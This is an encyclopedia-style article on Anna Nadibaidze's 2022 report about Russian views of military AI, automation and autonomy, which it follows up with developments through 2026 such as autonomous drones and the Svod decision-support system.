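# Anna Nadibaidze's "Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy" (2022)

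## What the report set out to do and the terms it separates

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work in war that would otherwise need human judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in a video feed or proposing a target. Officials and journalists often also use "AI" for much simpler military machines that follow fixed instructions or that a soldier steers from a distance. Anna Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, a report of about thirty pages, examines how Russia's political and military leaders think about these technologies and why they want them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, published it in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

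Nadibaidze was a doctoral researcher at the University of Southern Denmark when she wrote the report. She worked on AutoNorms, a project led by the political scientist Ingvild Bode that studied how AI in weapons and targeting shapes international norms on the use of force. The Center for War Studies' page *Anna Nadibaidze* lists her dissertation, dated 2021 to 2024, as a constructivist study of why states pursue AI, with Russia as the case. Constructivists hold that leaders' beliefs about what kind of country they govern help explain their actions, as do money and weapons. She presented the report as a first step in her doctoral work, which helps explain why it focuses mainly on what Russian leaders believed and only secondarily on what their arsenal could do. Since August 2025 she has been a postdoctoral researcher at the same university, on a project about how humans and machines share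 agency in military AI.

Nadibaidze argues that competition with the United States and China only partly explains Russia's military AI programme, which analysts often describe as a bid to catch up with those countries. Russia also has domestic reasons, including a very long border and a shrinking number of soldiers, and its leaders treat technological achievement as a mark of great power status, meaning recognition by other leading states as one of them. Some of Russia's leaders predict or welcome a smaller human role in war, while others, including Vladimir Putin, have voiced distrust of what AI can do. She concludes that Russia could be an influential player in military AI without having the most advanced technology.

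### What the evidence can bear

Nadibaidze worked from open sources: official speeches and statements, press releases, media reports, Russian military journals, academic papers and think tank reports. Many of the news items come from the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti or the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*.

This is good material for Nadibaidze's main question. If a minister boasts about combat robots (*boevye roboty*, the usual Russian term for unmanned military vehicles, whether remotely controlled or autonomous), the boast is evidence of what he wants Russians and foreigners to believe, even if the robots do not work. It is poor evidence about the robots themselves, because manufacturers want contracts and the Defence Ministry wants to look modern. Nadibaidze wrote that media reports and manufacturers' information make it difficult to judge capabilities or spending, and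 that assessing the quality of Russia's efforts was not her main objective, so the report was not meant as a measure of Russian weapons in 2022.

Nadibaidze notes that the Russian government itself also often named "chronic underfunding, brain drain and import dependence" as obstacles to the country's technological development. Such admissions deserve more trust than its announcements, because officials don't gain much by making them.

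The military journals have a different weakness. Officers write there for other officers and have less to sell, but much of what they write is forecasting. One example from *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the journal of the Russian General Staff, appears in *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022) by CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US military. In it, a lieutenant general and two co-authors discuss "controlled chaos", Clausewitz and the strategies of destruction and attrition, and they include unmanned and robotic machines in a list of features they expect future wars to share. The article shows how senior officers imagine war but contains very little about any particular machine.

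Others who study Russia from abroad face the same difficulty. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) used much the same kinds of material in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a CNA survey of more than 200 pages, and relied mostly on Russian news reports for the military chapters. They warned that many people who speak or write about AI may not understand it, and they asked CNA's own autonomy specialists to help judge the technical claims. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, complained of "breathless media coverage" of particular Russian systems and found serious analysis scarce. Fink also co-wrote the CNA survey, and Nadibaidze cites both works. Few specialists write about this in English, and when several of them agree, they may all be relying on the same story in the Russian press.

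In September 2022, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a short sequel to the survey, reported that open sources had not revealed any Russian use of AI or machine learning in the war in Ukraine. It added that AI is hard to spot because it lacks the usual visual signs. A photograph of a drone shows its wings and perhaps its warhead, but not whether a person or a program chose the target. Twenty months later CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that it was still often difficult to tell whether the Defence Ministry had used AI-enabled weapons.

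### Automation, autonomy and AI

People in Russia and elsewhere confuse these three words, so Nadibaidze defines them before she turns to anything else.

Nadibaidze distinguishes automation from autonomy by how predictable the machine's behaviour is. Automation means delegating a task to a machine that follows a fixed sequence of rules. Its behaviour is fairly predictable because somebody decided beforehand what it should do in each case. For example, a ship's gun that fires at any object approaching above a certain speed is automated. Autonomy means that a machine performs a task a human would ordinarily do, without detailed rules for each step. If a drone ordered to search a valley works out its own route, its operator cannot predict exactly where it will fly.

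Nadibaidze uses the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s definition of artificial intelligence as the ability of a computer, or a computer-controlled robot, to do things that people associate with intelligent beings. She treats AI as a means of raising a weapon's level of automation or autonomy. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, can do this, and so can applications such as computer vision. But a weapon can also be automated without machine learning.

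Nadibaidze uses the legal scholar Christof Heyns's definition of an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition does not require AI or unpredictability. The ship's gun qualifies if nobody has to approve each shot, even if it follows only a few simple rules. The term "autonomous weapon" therefore covers some machines that Nadibaidze's other definitions would class as merely automated, an overlap she does not address. The Russian Defence Ministry's working definition is broader still because it includes remote-controlled machines.

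People who agree on a definition of autonomy still have to establish whether a particular weapon acted autonomously. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya suggested that the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, had selected and attacked targets on its own during the civil war there. A loitering munition is a drone that can wait over an area before striking a target and destroying itself. Media around the world announced the first use of a lethal "killer robot", but Nadibaidze writes that it remained unclear whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously at the time.

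Diplomats discuss these weapons, which UN documents call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 member states, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) within the CCW handles the subject. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The latest talks ended in November 2026 with a pledge to hold further discussions to develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

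### The spectrum and the Russian words for it

Nadibaidze follows a book by Bode and Hendrik Huelss in placing weapons along a spectrum. It runs from remotely controlled weapons, which a person steers and fires from a distance, through weapons systems "with automated and autonomous features", to fully autonomous weapons.

That middle stretch of the spectrum is very wide, and a single machine can sit at different points for different jobs. A drone that flies itself home when it loses its radio link, but strikes only when its pilot presses a button, is well along the spectrum for navigation and at the very start of it for attack. When a manufacturer calls such a drone autonomous, we need to know which job the word refers to.

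Russian military writers use several terms for movement along the spectrum. A common one is *avtomatizatsiya* (automation). Others are *robotizatsiya*, the introduction of unmanned machines, and *intellektualizatsiya*, giving a machine some capacity to judge and learn. Nadibaidze lists these as alternatives without discussing their differences at length, and refers readers to Fink, who reviewed an article by Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences.

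For Burenok, intellectualisation begins when a computer can make decisions under serious uncertainty, using incomplete and mixed information, and can improve its own software to handle situations for which it has no algorithm. Much of what his colleagues called AI would not meet this definition. He complained of a "fashionable tendency" in Russian media and military writing to apply the name to any object with a few simple algorithms on board. He feared that this confusion would lead Russia away from developing real AI, which he thought immeasurably harder to build. Because he published this in *Voennaya Mysl*, the complaint comes from inside the Russian military establishment and carries more weight than it would from a Western sceptic.

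The meaning of "robot" is just as unsettled. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, a study for the US Army, collected Russian definitions from 1983 onwards. One group of Russian experts remarked that people sometimes apply the word to a toy radio-controlled car, and even to a smart missile. Four authors in *Voennaya Mysl* in 2019 wanted to reserve it for systems with AI that function independently of a human being. They divided these into programmed machines, which follow a strict plan, adaptive machines, which adjust themselves within a set of known situations, and intelligent machines, which organise their own actions in real combat while a human keeps only passive control. Nadibaidze reports that the combat robots Russia was using when she wrote were remotely operated, so they would not have counted as robots under the 2019 definition.

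Nadibaidze judged Russia better at automated and remotely controlled weapons than at building machine learning into them, though she did not claim that it led the world in either. Part of the explanation is that Russia had more practice with automation and remote control. The Red Army tested remotely controlled tanks before and during the Second World War, and automatic air defence systems followed in the Cold War. Russia also lacked things that machine learning depends on. It imported its semiconductors, 69 per cent of businesses in a 2019 survey reported a shortage of AI specialists, and private investment in AI fell by almost a quarter in 2020.

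The patent figures she cites fit this pattern. Russia accounted for about 2 per cent of the world's robotics patents from 2005 to 2019, but 17 per cent of those in military robotics. It was outside the top ten countries for publications on AI or machine learning. These are crude measures, and none of them counts working weapons, but they are consistent with Burenok's point that algorithms for a weapon are easier to write than algorithms for commanding troops. A weapon has a narrow job, whereas in command, as he put it, similar situations do not repeat themselves.

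### A drone, a ground vehicle and a person watching

Nadibaidze summarises a trial that *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported in August 2021. A drone found a target and sent its coordinates to a ground vehicle. The vehicle would then decide whether to attack, while a human operator could observe everything through the machines' cameras.

The drone could have "found" the target in several ways, all of which would yield the same coordinates and the same newspaper story. A pilot may have flown the drone and marked the target on a screen, in which case a person made the choice and the drone was under remote control. The drone may have compared its sensor data with a stored outline, which would be automation. Or it may have used software trained on many images to tell a tank from a tractor.

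Sending the coordinates involves no decision. Any radio link with a fixed message format can do it. *Avtomatizatsiya* describes this kind of step well.

How close this comes to autonomy then depends on the vehicle. If it was programmed to attack anything within range at the coordinates, it followed a rule, and the real choice lay with whoever wrote the rule and whoever or whatever picked the target. If it used its own sensors to determine whether the target was an enemy and whether to fire, it came much closer to autonomy. Under Heyns's definition, the two machines together would count as an autonomous weapons system in either case, as long as the drone picked the target itself and no human had to step in before the shot.

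The summary leaves open whether a human had to step in. An operator watching through a camera may have to approve the attack before it happens, may only be able to cancel it, or may have no way to intervene. If he can only cancel it, his control depends on how much time he has and how good the picture is. The phrase "able to observe" fits all three arrangements, though they belong at quite different points on the spectrum.

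Russian specialists' writing from two years before the 2021 trial gives some reason for caution. Thomas quotes a 2019 article on armed ground robots which stated that only a human, working by remote control, had the authority to decide to open fire. He also describes Unikum, a Russian system for controlling robots in groups, which could assign roles to ten machines at once, send them to favourable positions and search for targets. An operator remained responsible for the attack. The vehicle in the 2021 trial may have gone further, but it is at least as likely that it proposed an attack and waited for its operator, and that the newspaper used "decide" to describe this.

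## Putin's remark about ruling the world and the reasons behind Russia's interest

In an address opening the Russian school year on 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin called AI the future of Russia and of humanity. He said that whoever led in the field would "become the ruler of the world". He also warned that AI would bring threats that were "difficult to predict", but people quote this warning much less often.

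Analysts usually take the sentence about ruling the world as proof that Russia is in a race for power with the United States and China. Lifeboat's *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race*, for example, opens with it and then calls Russia "a laggard" six years later. Samuel Bendett, who co-wrote the CNA survey, has a more modest reading, which implies that Putin was talking mainly to Russians. The American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC) quotes Bendett describing Putin's urgings as "a recognition of Russia's current place" in the technology race, and of the need for the government, companies and the military to find the resources to stay in it.

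Nadibaidze argues that an AI race only partly explains Russia's interest, because several reasons Russian officials gave for wanting military AI would still hold if the United States and China stopped work on it. In a later journal article on the leadership's AI narrative, she adds that she does not regard Putin's 2017 remark as the moment when AI became prominent in official speech.

### Reasons at home

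Russia's leaders would like to guard the country's long border, and the waters where it claims exclusive economic rights, with fewer people stationed there, using remotely controlled cameras, sensors and drones. The Arctic is especially suited to this because few people want to be posted there and machines can be built for the cold. In June 2021 Alexey Rakhmanov, the head of the United Shipbuilding Corporation, said its companies planned to design an underwater robot to guard the Arctic continental shelf and its drilling platforms.

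The armed forces were also short of people. The Defence Ministry wanted fewer conscripts and better training for those who remained, and machines that could replace soldiers at the front suited that plan. But people still have to build, program and repair the machines, and Nadibaidze cites a survey in which 53 per cent of Russian IT students said they wanted to leave the country.

Limited money was another reason for Russia's interest. Defence spending had fallen since 2015 and 2016, and in 2020 the government spent more on the economy than on defence for the first time since 2014. It planned to spend 2.6 per cent of GDP on national security in 2022, which left its budget well below those of the United States and China. Two writers in the weekly *Voenno-Promyshlennyy Kurier* ("Military-Industrial Courier") argued in 2019 that Russia should therefore stop trying to catch up in everything and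 choose the technologies that would matter decades later. This is a reasonable argument for being selective, but it applies to any promising technology, and AI is not especially cheap. The invasion of Ukraine soon made the spending plans obsolete.

Officials and military writers also hoped that AI would reduce human error and soldiers' mental load. One article that Nadibaidze cites predicts that underwater robots will give a ship's commander a better picture of his surroundings, so that he can decide sooner. This is plausible, since a tired officer following several sensors at once will miss things, but Nadibaidze reports no trials that tested the prediction.

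### Rivals abroad

Russia's security establishment closely follows military AI in other countries, including the United States, China, Israel and South Korea. In October 2021, for instance, *Voennaya Mysl* published an article on how Pentagon leaders viewed new technology for commanding troops.

Russia has modelled some of its research institutions on foreign ones. In 2012 the government created the Advanced Research Foundation as a counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, called it a "scientific and technological predator". The Defence Ministry's technology park, ERA, followed in 2018, and its division into research clusters reportedly imitates Chinese institutions. Azerbaijan's use of drones and loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 also seems to have strengthened the Russian view that drones were among the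 most promising uses of AI.

Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, gave a broader explanation in 2017. He wrote that combat robots had become a symbol of the armed forces' renaissance, a promising export product and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. Robots can serve as symbols or signals before they work properly, but foreign buyers will eventually want to see them perform.

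### The status argument

Kozyulin's remark about symbols is close to Nadibaidze's main argument, which starts from the long association between science and Russian greatness. Valentina Matviyenko, who chairs the upper house of parliament, wrote in 2017 that science and technology had been key to Russia's development throughout its history. She quoted the scientist Mikhail Lomonosov, who said that the honour of the Russian people required them to show their ability in science.

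Russian leaders present space flight and nuclear weapons as Russia's great modern achievements, which few other countries have matched. They present AI as the next technology that distinguishes a great power. If it is, Russia cannot rely on its old achievements and has to master AI as well.

Status also depends on what other countries think. Russia's leaders want other great powers to take them seriously in a world they describe as multipolar, meaning led by several powers instead of the United States alone. Nadibaidze suggests that military technology is especially useful for this because it also shows that the Russian army has revived.

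Putin's statements from 2019 fit this argument better than his 2017 remark. He said that Russia "must, and can, become one of the global leaders" in AI, and that this was a question of Russia's place in the world. Being one of several leaders is a much smaller ambition than ruling the world, and is what we would expect from someone who wants to belong to a club. He also noted that many developed countries already had national AI plans, and said Russia must ensure its "technological sovereignty" in the field, meaning it should make key technologies at home.

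Nadibaidze's later article develops the argument using ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A state can be safe from invasion and still lack this, for instance if its leaders believe it is a great power but other countries keep treating it as a lesser one. The need persists because leaders can never be certain that others recognise them.

Nadibaidze searched the websites of the Russian president, the government and three news agencies for statements and images about AI. She found a recurring story in which the state guides Russia towards leadership in AI despite obstacles. In this story, Russia competes, modernises and attains technological sovereignty, as its leaders expect a great power to do. Nadibaidze argues that the story can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because telling it helps the leaders hold on to their idea of Russia in uncertain times.

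This would explain why talk of AI leadership continued after the 2022 invasion, when Russia's weaknesses became easier to see. But it may have continued simply because governments bluff and Russian officials have good reasons not to contradict their president in public.

### Zysk's account: hope and fear

Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, gives more weight to military competition. In *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), she describes two forces that push Russia towards AI.

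One reason for Russia's interest is the hope of gaining an advantage. Russian officials accept that matching the United States and NATO weapon for weapon would take a long time, and they see AI as a quicker way to narrow the gap. In 2021 Putin argued that AI could bring a breakthrough in hypersonic weapons, lasers and robotics. Russia also hopes for economic gains. German Gref, the head of the state-owned bank Sberbank, predicted in 2022 that AI could add 1 per cent to Russia's GDP by 2025.

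Russia is also driven by the fear that an enemy will develop better AI first. Such an enemy might find weaknesses that Russia did not know it had, and win a conflict before any fighting started. Anyone who believes this will see falling behind as a threat to the country's existence. Zysk therefore concludes that Russian leaders see AI as a necessity.

The two accounts overlap considerably. Zysk also writes about Russia's place in the international hierarchy, but she treats it largely as a result of military and economic strength, whereas Nadibaidze thinks Russian leaders want recognition for its own sake. Nadibaidze is also more suspicious of the word "necessity", arguing that no technology follows a fixed path and that policymakers decide how to use it. Zysk's account is compatible with this argument because she is describing how things look from Moscow. Still, even a leader who sincerely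 believes he has no choice must decide what to build, and he cannot choose between a robot tank and better air defence software on the basis of fear of the Americans alone.

### What would tell the motives apart

Much of Nadibaidze's evidence comes from speeches, and it is hard to tell from them whether Russia is interested in AI more for better weapons or for recognition. An official with either motive would give much the same speech. Decisions that serve one motive but undermine the other would be more informative.

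The secrecy around some of Russia's work points to a military motive, since a country cannot win recognition for something that others cannot see. Nadibaidze notes that few details are available about the Defence Ministry's robotics research centre because its work is secret. In July 2022 the government adopted a concept for weapons that use AI, and according to Zysk the document appears to be classified. However, secrecy can also hide poor results.

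Russia's publicity for its robots suggests motives other than military advantage. In 2021 it issued postage stamps showing the humanoid robot F.E.D.O.R., a drone, an underwater vehicle and the Marker ground robot. The stamps had no military use, but they were also very cheap, so they show that the government enjoyed displaying its robots, not that it gave up anything useful to do so.

Russia's choice of suppliers could also reveal its motives. A government that cared only about performance would use the best parts it could get, wherever they came from. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, reports that a supposedly Russian-made computer, the Delta Sprut XL, uses smuggled AI chips. Using those chips fits a practical interest in performance, but calling the computer Russian looks more like a concern for status, or at least for what the Kremlin wants to hear about self-sufficiency.

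In some cases, the two motives can't be separated. In a 2018 speech, Putin showed missiles flying towards the east coast of the United States. Solovyeva and Yablokov see the speech as a radical expression of the Kremlin's faith in Russian technology, which they think partly explains its confrontation with the West. But the missiles impress other countries because they could hit those countries, so the display served both purposes.

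On this evidence, the desire for status explains what Russian leaders say and show better than it explains what the army needs or buys. A fuller answer would require military budgets and records of closed meetings, which the government keeps secret.

### Sovereignty and war since 2022

Putin called for technological sovereignty in 2019, but the sanctions that followed the invasion made it far more urgent. FPRI's *Understanding Russia's Efforts at Technological Sovereignty* (2022) found that the official story of success was far from reality. Experts judged that Russia's electronics and car industries could not replace imported parts. Sanctions and the departure of IT specialists also threatened the country's work on AI and robotics.

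The war also gave Russia a more immediate military reason to want AI. Ukraine was using drones, as well as facial recognition to identify Russian forces. According to Zysk, Putin told the Defence Ministry's leaders that the most effective weapons were those that worked fast and almost automatically. He wanted information from drones to reach every soldier, and better drones became an "urgent task" for the defence industry in 2023.

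Status remained part of Russia's official case for AI. In November 2025 Putin announced a new "headquarters" to speed up the development of Russian-made AI, according to Sokolov. That month Modern Diplomacy's *Russia Says AI Will Create a New 'Nuclear Club' of Global Powers* (2025) reported a Russian comparison between advanced AI and nuclear weapons, almost exactly the link Nadibaidze had described almost four years earlier. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) describes a new law that puts domestic AI models under state control, and Moscow's plan to export the same arrangement.

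Talk of sovereignty may also be meant to influence foreigners. In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) analyses such talk as a form of reflexive control, a Russian term for leading an opponent to make the decision you want. If he is right, some of these statements are attempts to shape how other countries govern AI, and are weaker evidence of Russia's own motives than they seem.

Putin spoke about sovereignty again on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, Russia's annual AI conference. He said that Russia must not end up in a position where others could cut it off from technology, according to Vedomosti's *What Putin Said About AI Strategy, Sovereign Models and Bans* (2026). Shilova's *Putin Speaks at the AI Journey Conference* (2026) reports that he also proposed updating the national AI strategy to run until 2036. According to Infox.ru's *Without AI Technology Life Will Soon Become Impossible*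 (2026), he linked the need for sovereign AI to the problem of models trained on other people's values.

Russia's interest in AI is mostly about security. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025) describe the Russian approach this way in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, and after several years of sanctions the fear of being cut off is reasonable. Russia still depends on foreign chips, and its AI companies were already short of chips and electricity when Ukrainian drones struck Sber and Yandex data centres in October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

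One of the domestic reasons Nadibaidze gave in 2022 has also persisted. Vedomosti reported that Putin said at the same conference that AI could help Russia overcome its limited demographic and labour resources. Nadibaidze had written about a shortage of soldiers, and Putin was now also talking about a shortage of workers.

The products that companies make are the clearest sign of wartime need. Kontur, a Ukrainian group that works on sanctions, studied 106 Russian AI companies in October 2026. Its study, *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, found that developers of Russian drones used AI mainly to navigate without GPS and to recognise people and vehicles. Kontur wants tighter sanctions, so it has a reason to stress the companies' military role, but both uses address practical problems at the front, where jamming can leave a drone without GPS or a link to its pilot.

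## Combat robots: what was promised and what reached the battlefield

Nadibaidze records that in 2014 the Russian Defence Ministry set a target of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power robotic, or partly or fully autonomous, by 2025. The target was part of a programme for developing military robots. Also in 2014, the ministry adopted a concept for their use up to 2030.

The goal is difficult to check because the percentage depends on what is counted. Nadibaidze describes it as a share of combat power, which would require estimating what each weapon contributes in battle. The news outlet RBC, in a 2014 headline she cites, described it as the share of robots among the ministry's armaments, which would require only counting equipment. "Robotic" also covers remotely controlled machines, so an army could meet the goal by buying enough piloted drones, even if none of its weapons chose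 their own targets.

### The institutions and Shoigu's announcement

The Russian government usually pursues new technology from the top down, through a national project, a working group or a commission. Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister until 2024, led a commission meant to give the ministry's departments a common approach to robots.

Rostec, the largest state corporation in the field, is made up of hundreds of companies, including the arms maker Kalashnikov and the United Aircraft Corporation. The Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to DARPA, had about 40 projects in 2020 and an estimated budget of $63 million for 2021. The defence ministry created ERA, its technology park at Anapa, to shorten the time between an idea and a finished weapon. Nadibaidze notes disagreement about whether the foundation and ERA had succeeded. One complaint was that the foundation, unlike DARPA,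 only supported ideas from elsewhere and did not start its own projects.

In April 2021 Russia's defence ministry announced plans for its first robotic unit, equipped with machines such as the Uran-9, an unmanned tank. In May Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said that Russia had begun producing combat robots that could wage war autonomously. The ministry also promised to create an AI department with its own budget by December, but the department was still a work in progress when Nadibaidze finished her report.

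Nadibaidze found that most Russian combat robots were still in research and development, and that operators steered the ones in use remotely. In October 2021 General Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the land forces, said that they would begin a trial operation of the Uran-9 in 2022, although Shoigu's statement gives the impression that the robots were ready.

These accounts can be reconciled. Nadibaidze writes that the Uran-9 could operate by remote control or autonomously, so a factory may have been producing a robot with an autonomous mode that the army did not yet use in combat. Shoigu's statement would then be true in a narrow sense, but it would be little evidence of what the army could do. At the United Nations, meanwhile, Russian diplomats maintained that such weapons did not yet exist.

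### The machines in 2021

Russia had already used the Uran-9 in Syria, where it had what Nadibaidze calls "notable failures" that its developers were still trying to correct. She cites a 2018 article from the Russian newspaper *Nasha Versiya*, which said in the headline that the Defence Ministry was spending money on combat robots without success. In September 2021 the army used the Uran-9 for reconnaissance and fire support in the Zapad-2021 exercise, together with another unmanned vehicle, the Nerekhta. This was an easier test than Syria because the organisers of an exercise choose the ground and decide what the enemy does.

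The Advanced Research Foundation's ground robot, Marker, came closer to autonomy. In a 2021 experiment it patrolled the Vostochny cosmodrome, a spaceport in Russia's Far East, without a driver, using computer vision and other sensors to avoid obstacles. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported the test, and Nadibaidze describes the patrol as fully autonomous. That may be a fair description of the driving, but nothing in her account suggests that Marker had to tell intruders from technicians or decide whether to shoot. The foundation planned more robots to guard important sites, which seems a sensible job for a machine that has only been shown to drive itself.

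Drones had a better combat record than the ground robots, although people still controlled them remotely. Putin said in 2021 that the army had more than 2,000 drones. Kronstadt's Orion drone had reportedly attacked targets in Syria. The United Aircraft Corporation showed the first prototype of a more ambitious model, the Okhotnik heavy strike drone, in December 2021 and expected it to enter service in 2024. Kronstadt had just finished a factory that, according to its director, would make dozens of drones a year.

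### Money, people and chips

The Russian government planned to invest 5.26 billion roubles (about $70 million) in AI until 2024, only slightly more than the Advanced Research Foundation's budget for one year. In 2021, the government set aside 1.5 billion roubles (about $20 million) for AI developers. AI start-ups had received no visible government support until some point between 2010 and 2015.

Russia had a much larger share of military robotics patents than of robotics patents overall, which suggests that its engineers were concentrating on weapons and had little civilian robotics to draw on. Russian factories were slow to adopt robots. In 2018, Shoigu called on civilian and military scientists to work together, but Nadibaidze found that cooperation with industry was still underdeveloped three years later. Specialists were emigrating and Russia relied on imported semiconductors, which made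 it harder to build a stronger civilian industry.

### From a low-tech invasion to drones that recognise targets

Russia's leaders had presented combat robots as a sign of military revival. In 2023 Nadibaidze argued that the country's low-tech campaign in Ukraine had discredited their story of a modernised army. This fits CNA's finding in September 2022 that open sources showed no Russian use of AI in the war.

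In April 2026, by contrast, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists examined V2Us that their forces had intercepted and found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. The drones also appeared to choose targets on their own and to coordinate with one another in flight.

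Until recently, both armies used target recognition on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, according to Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026). With most such drones, an operator picks a target and the software keeps the drone locked onto it. In the V2U, if the Ukrainian analysis is right, the software picks the target too. The word "likely" in the CSIS summary is therefore important, although the study's introduction treats the arrival of fully autonomous weapons as established fact.

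The ministry also had not expected the new drones to come from civilian engineers and volunteers. According to CSIS, these developers typically start a project in something like a garage, and the state pays for mass production once the design has worked at the front. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone that destroys itself in striking its target, is one example. This process is almost the reverse of the top-down system Nadibaidze described. CSIS also found that companies with both civilian and military customers used AI most successfully, because they had more data and more chances to test their software. This supports her view that weak civilian industry was holding the military back.

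The government nevertheless continues to set large targets. A draft strategy calls for about 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. Sokolov reports that in December 2025 the Kremlin completed an armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, with AI in fields ranging from air defence to strategic nuclear forces. Like the 30 per cent target in 2014, these are plans, not evidence of what the army will have.

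### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August *The New York Times* reported that, according to Ukrainian investigators, AI had been choosing the drone's final target. The newspaper relied on military officials, drone experts and forensic specialists who had examined the wreckage.

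According to the investigators, people chose the petrol station, and operators directed the drone, a Molniya, towards it. The software, which had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, was meant to pick one to hit during the final approach. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded nearby.

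Investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones also carried small Nvidia computers. The data were not encrypted, so experts could examine images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed what kinds of target the software had been trained to attack.

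The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that no operator could redirect or stop the drone near its target, but the same would be true of a drone that flew to fixed coordinates and exploded. Only the code is evidence that the software could choose between objects. If the experts read the code correctly, the drone meets Heyns's definition of an autonomous weapons system.

Outsiders can't easily check the experts' reading. As Meduza points out, the newspaper published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in each. The evidence also comes from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed what the computers in the photographs were.

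It is also uncertain how much the software's target selection contributed to the deaths. The drone missed the tanks it was supposedly looking for, so the immediate cause of the deaths may have been its failure to fly around a building. Whoever sent it to a petrol station in a city had already put civilians in danger, whatever target the software selected.

Accounts differ on what was new about the strike. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports more broadly that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) suggests that Russia may never before have deployed a drone that relied entirely on its own AI to choose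 a target and explode. Dubow's suggestion is hard to reconcile with what CSIS wrote about the V2U in April, or with Ukraine's statement that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Bondar's narrower claim is the safest of the three.

The computer on board was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian robotics product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia said it did not sell the device in Russia, but that resellers offered it widely and it could not track where each one went. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same model in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings indicated that it was made in March 2025, three years after the full-scale invasion and after Western countries had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

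CSIS counted 705 components useful for AI in Russian unmanned systems. American companies accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, and Chinese companies for less than 9 per cent of all the components. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Both findings can be true because an American chip can reach Russia through a Chinese reseller.

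### Svod, a system that informs soldiers

Russia also uses software to help its soldiers understand what is happening around them. The main example is Svod, which Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin described in Kommersant's *AI Has Already Become a Factor of Military Superiority* (2026), an interview from 24 November. Svod is a set of connected digital services that provide information about enemy aircraft, electronic warfare, engineering works and other conditions at the front. It also lets units share targets, so a unit that spots an enemy vehicle, for example, can send the vehicle's position to another unit on the same part of the front.

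The ministry first tried Svod in 2025 with one of its six groupings of forces in the war. Shcherbinin said that by September 2026 all six were using it "to one extent or another", and that the ministry had therefore met its deadline. But a handful of users in each grouping would satisfy that description, and he said that one of the next tasks was to increase the number of users. Khomyakov writes in *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (2026) that the ministry also supports digital tools that civilians and soldiers have developed on their own, much as it adopted drones from volunteers.

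On this account, Svod is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers and sorts battlefield information or suggests options while a person makes the decision. It is not a weapon, because it does not attack anything. A soldier may use its information to choose a target, but he or someone else still has to decide to fire. Shcherbinin also distinguished Svod from the ministry's automated system for commanding troops, and said that both ordinary soldiers and commanders could use it.

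Shcherbinin also described software that has more influence over the choice of target. It combines data from sensors, satellites and open sources, identifies objects and recommends which ones to strike. It can also suggest a weapon based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. He compared it to the products of the American companies Palantir and Anduril and said some Russian versions were in combat trials, as Kommersant reported separately. The newspaper did not describe them as part of Svod.

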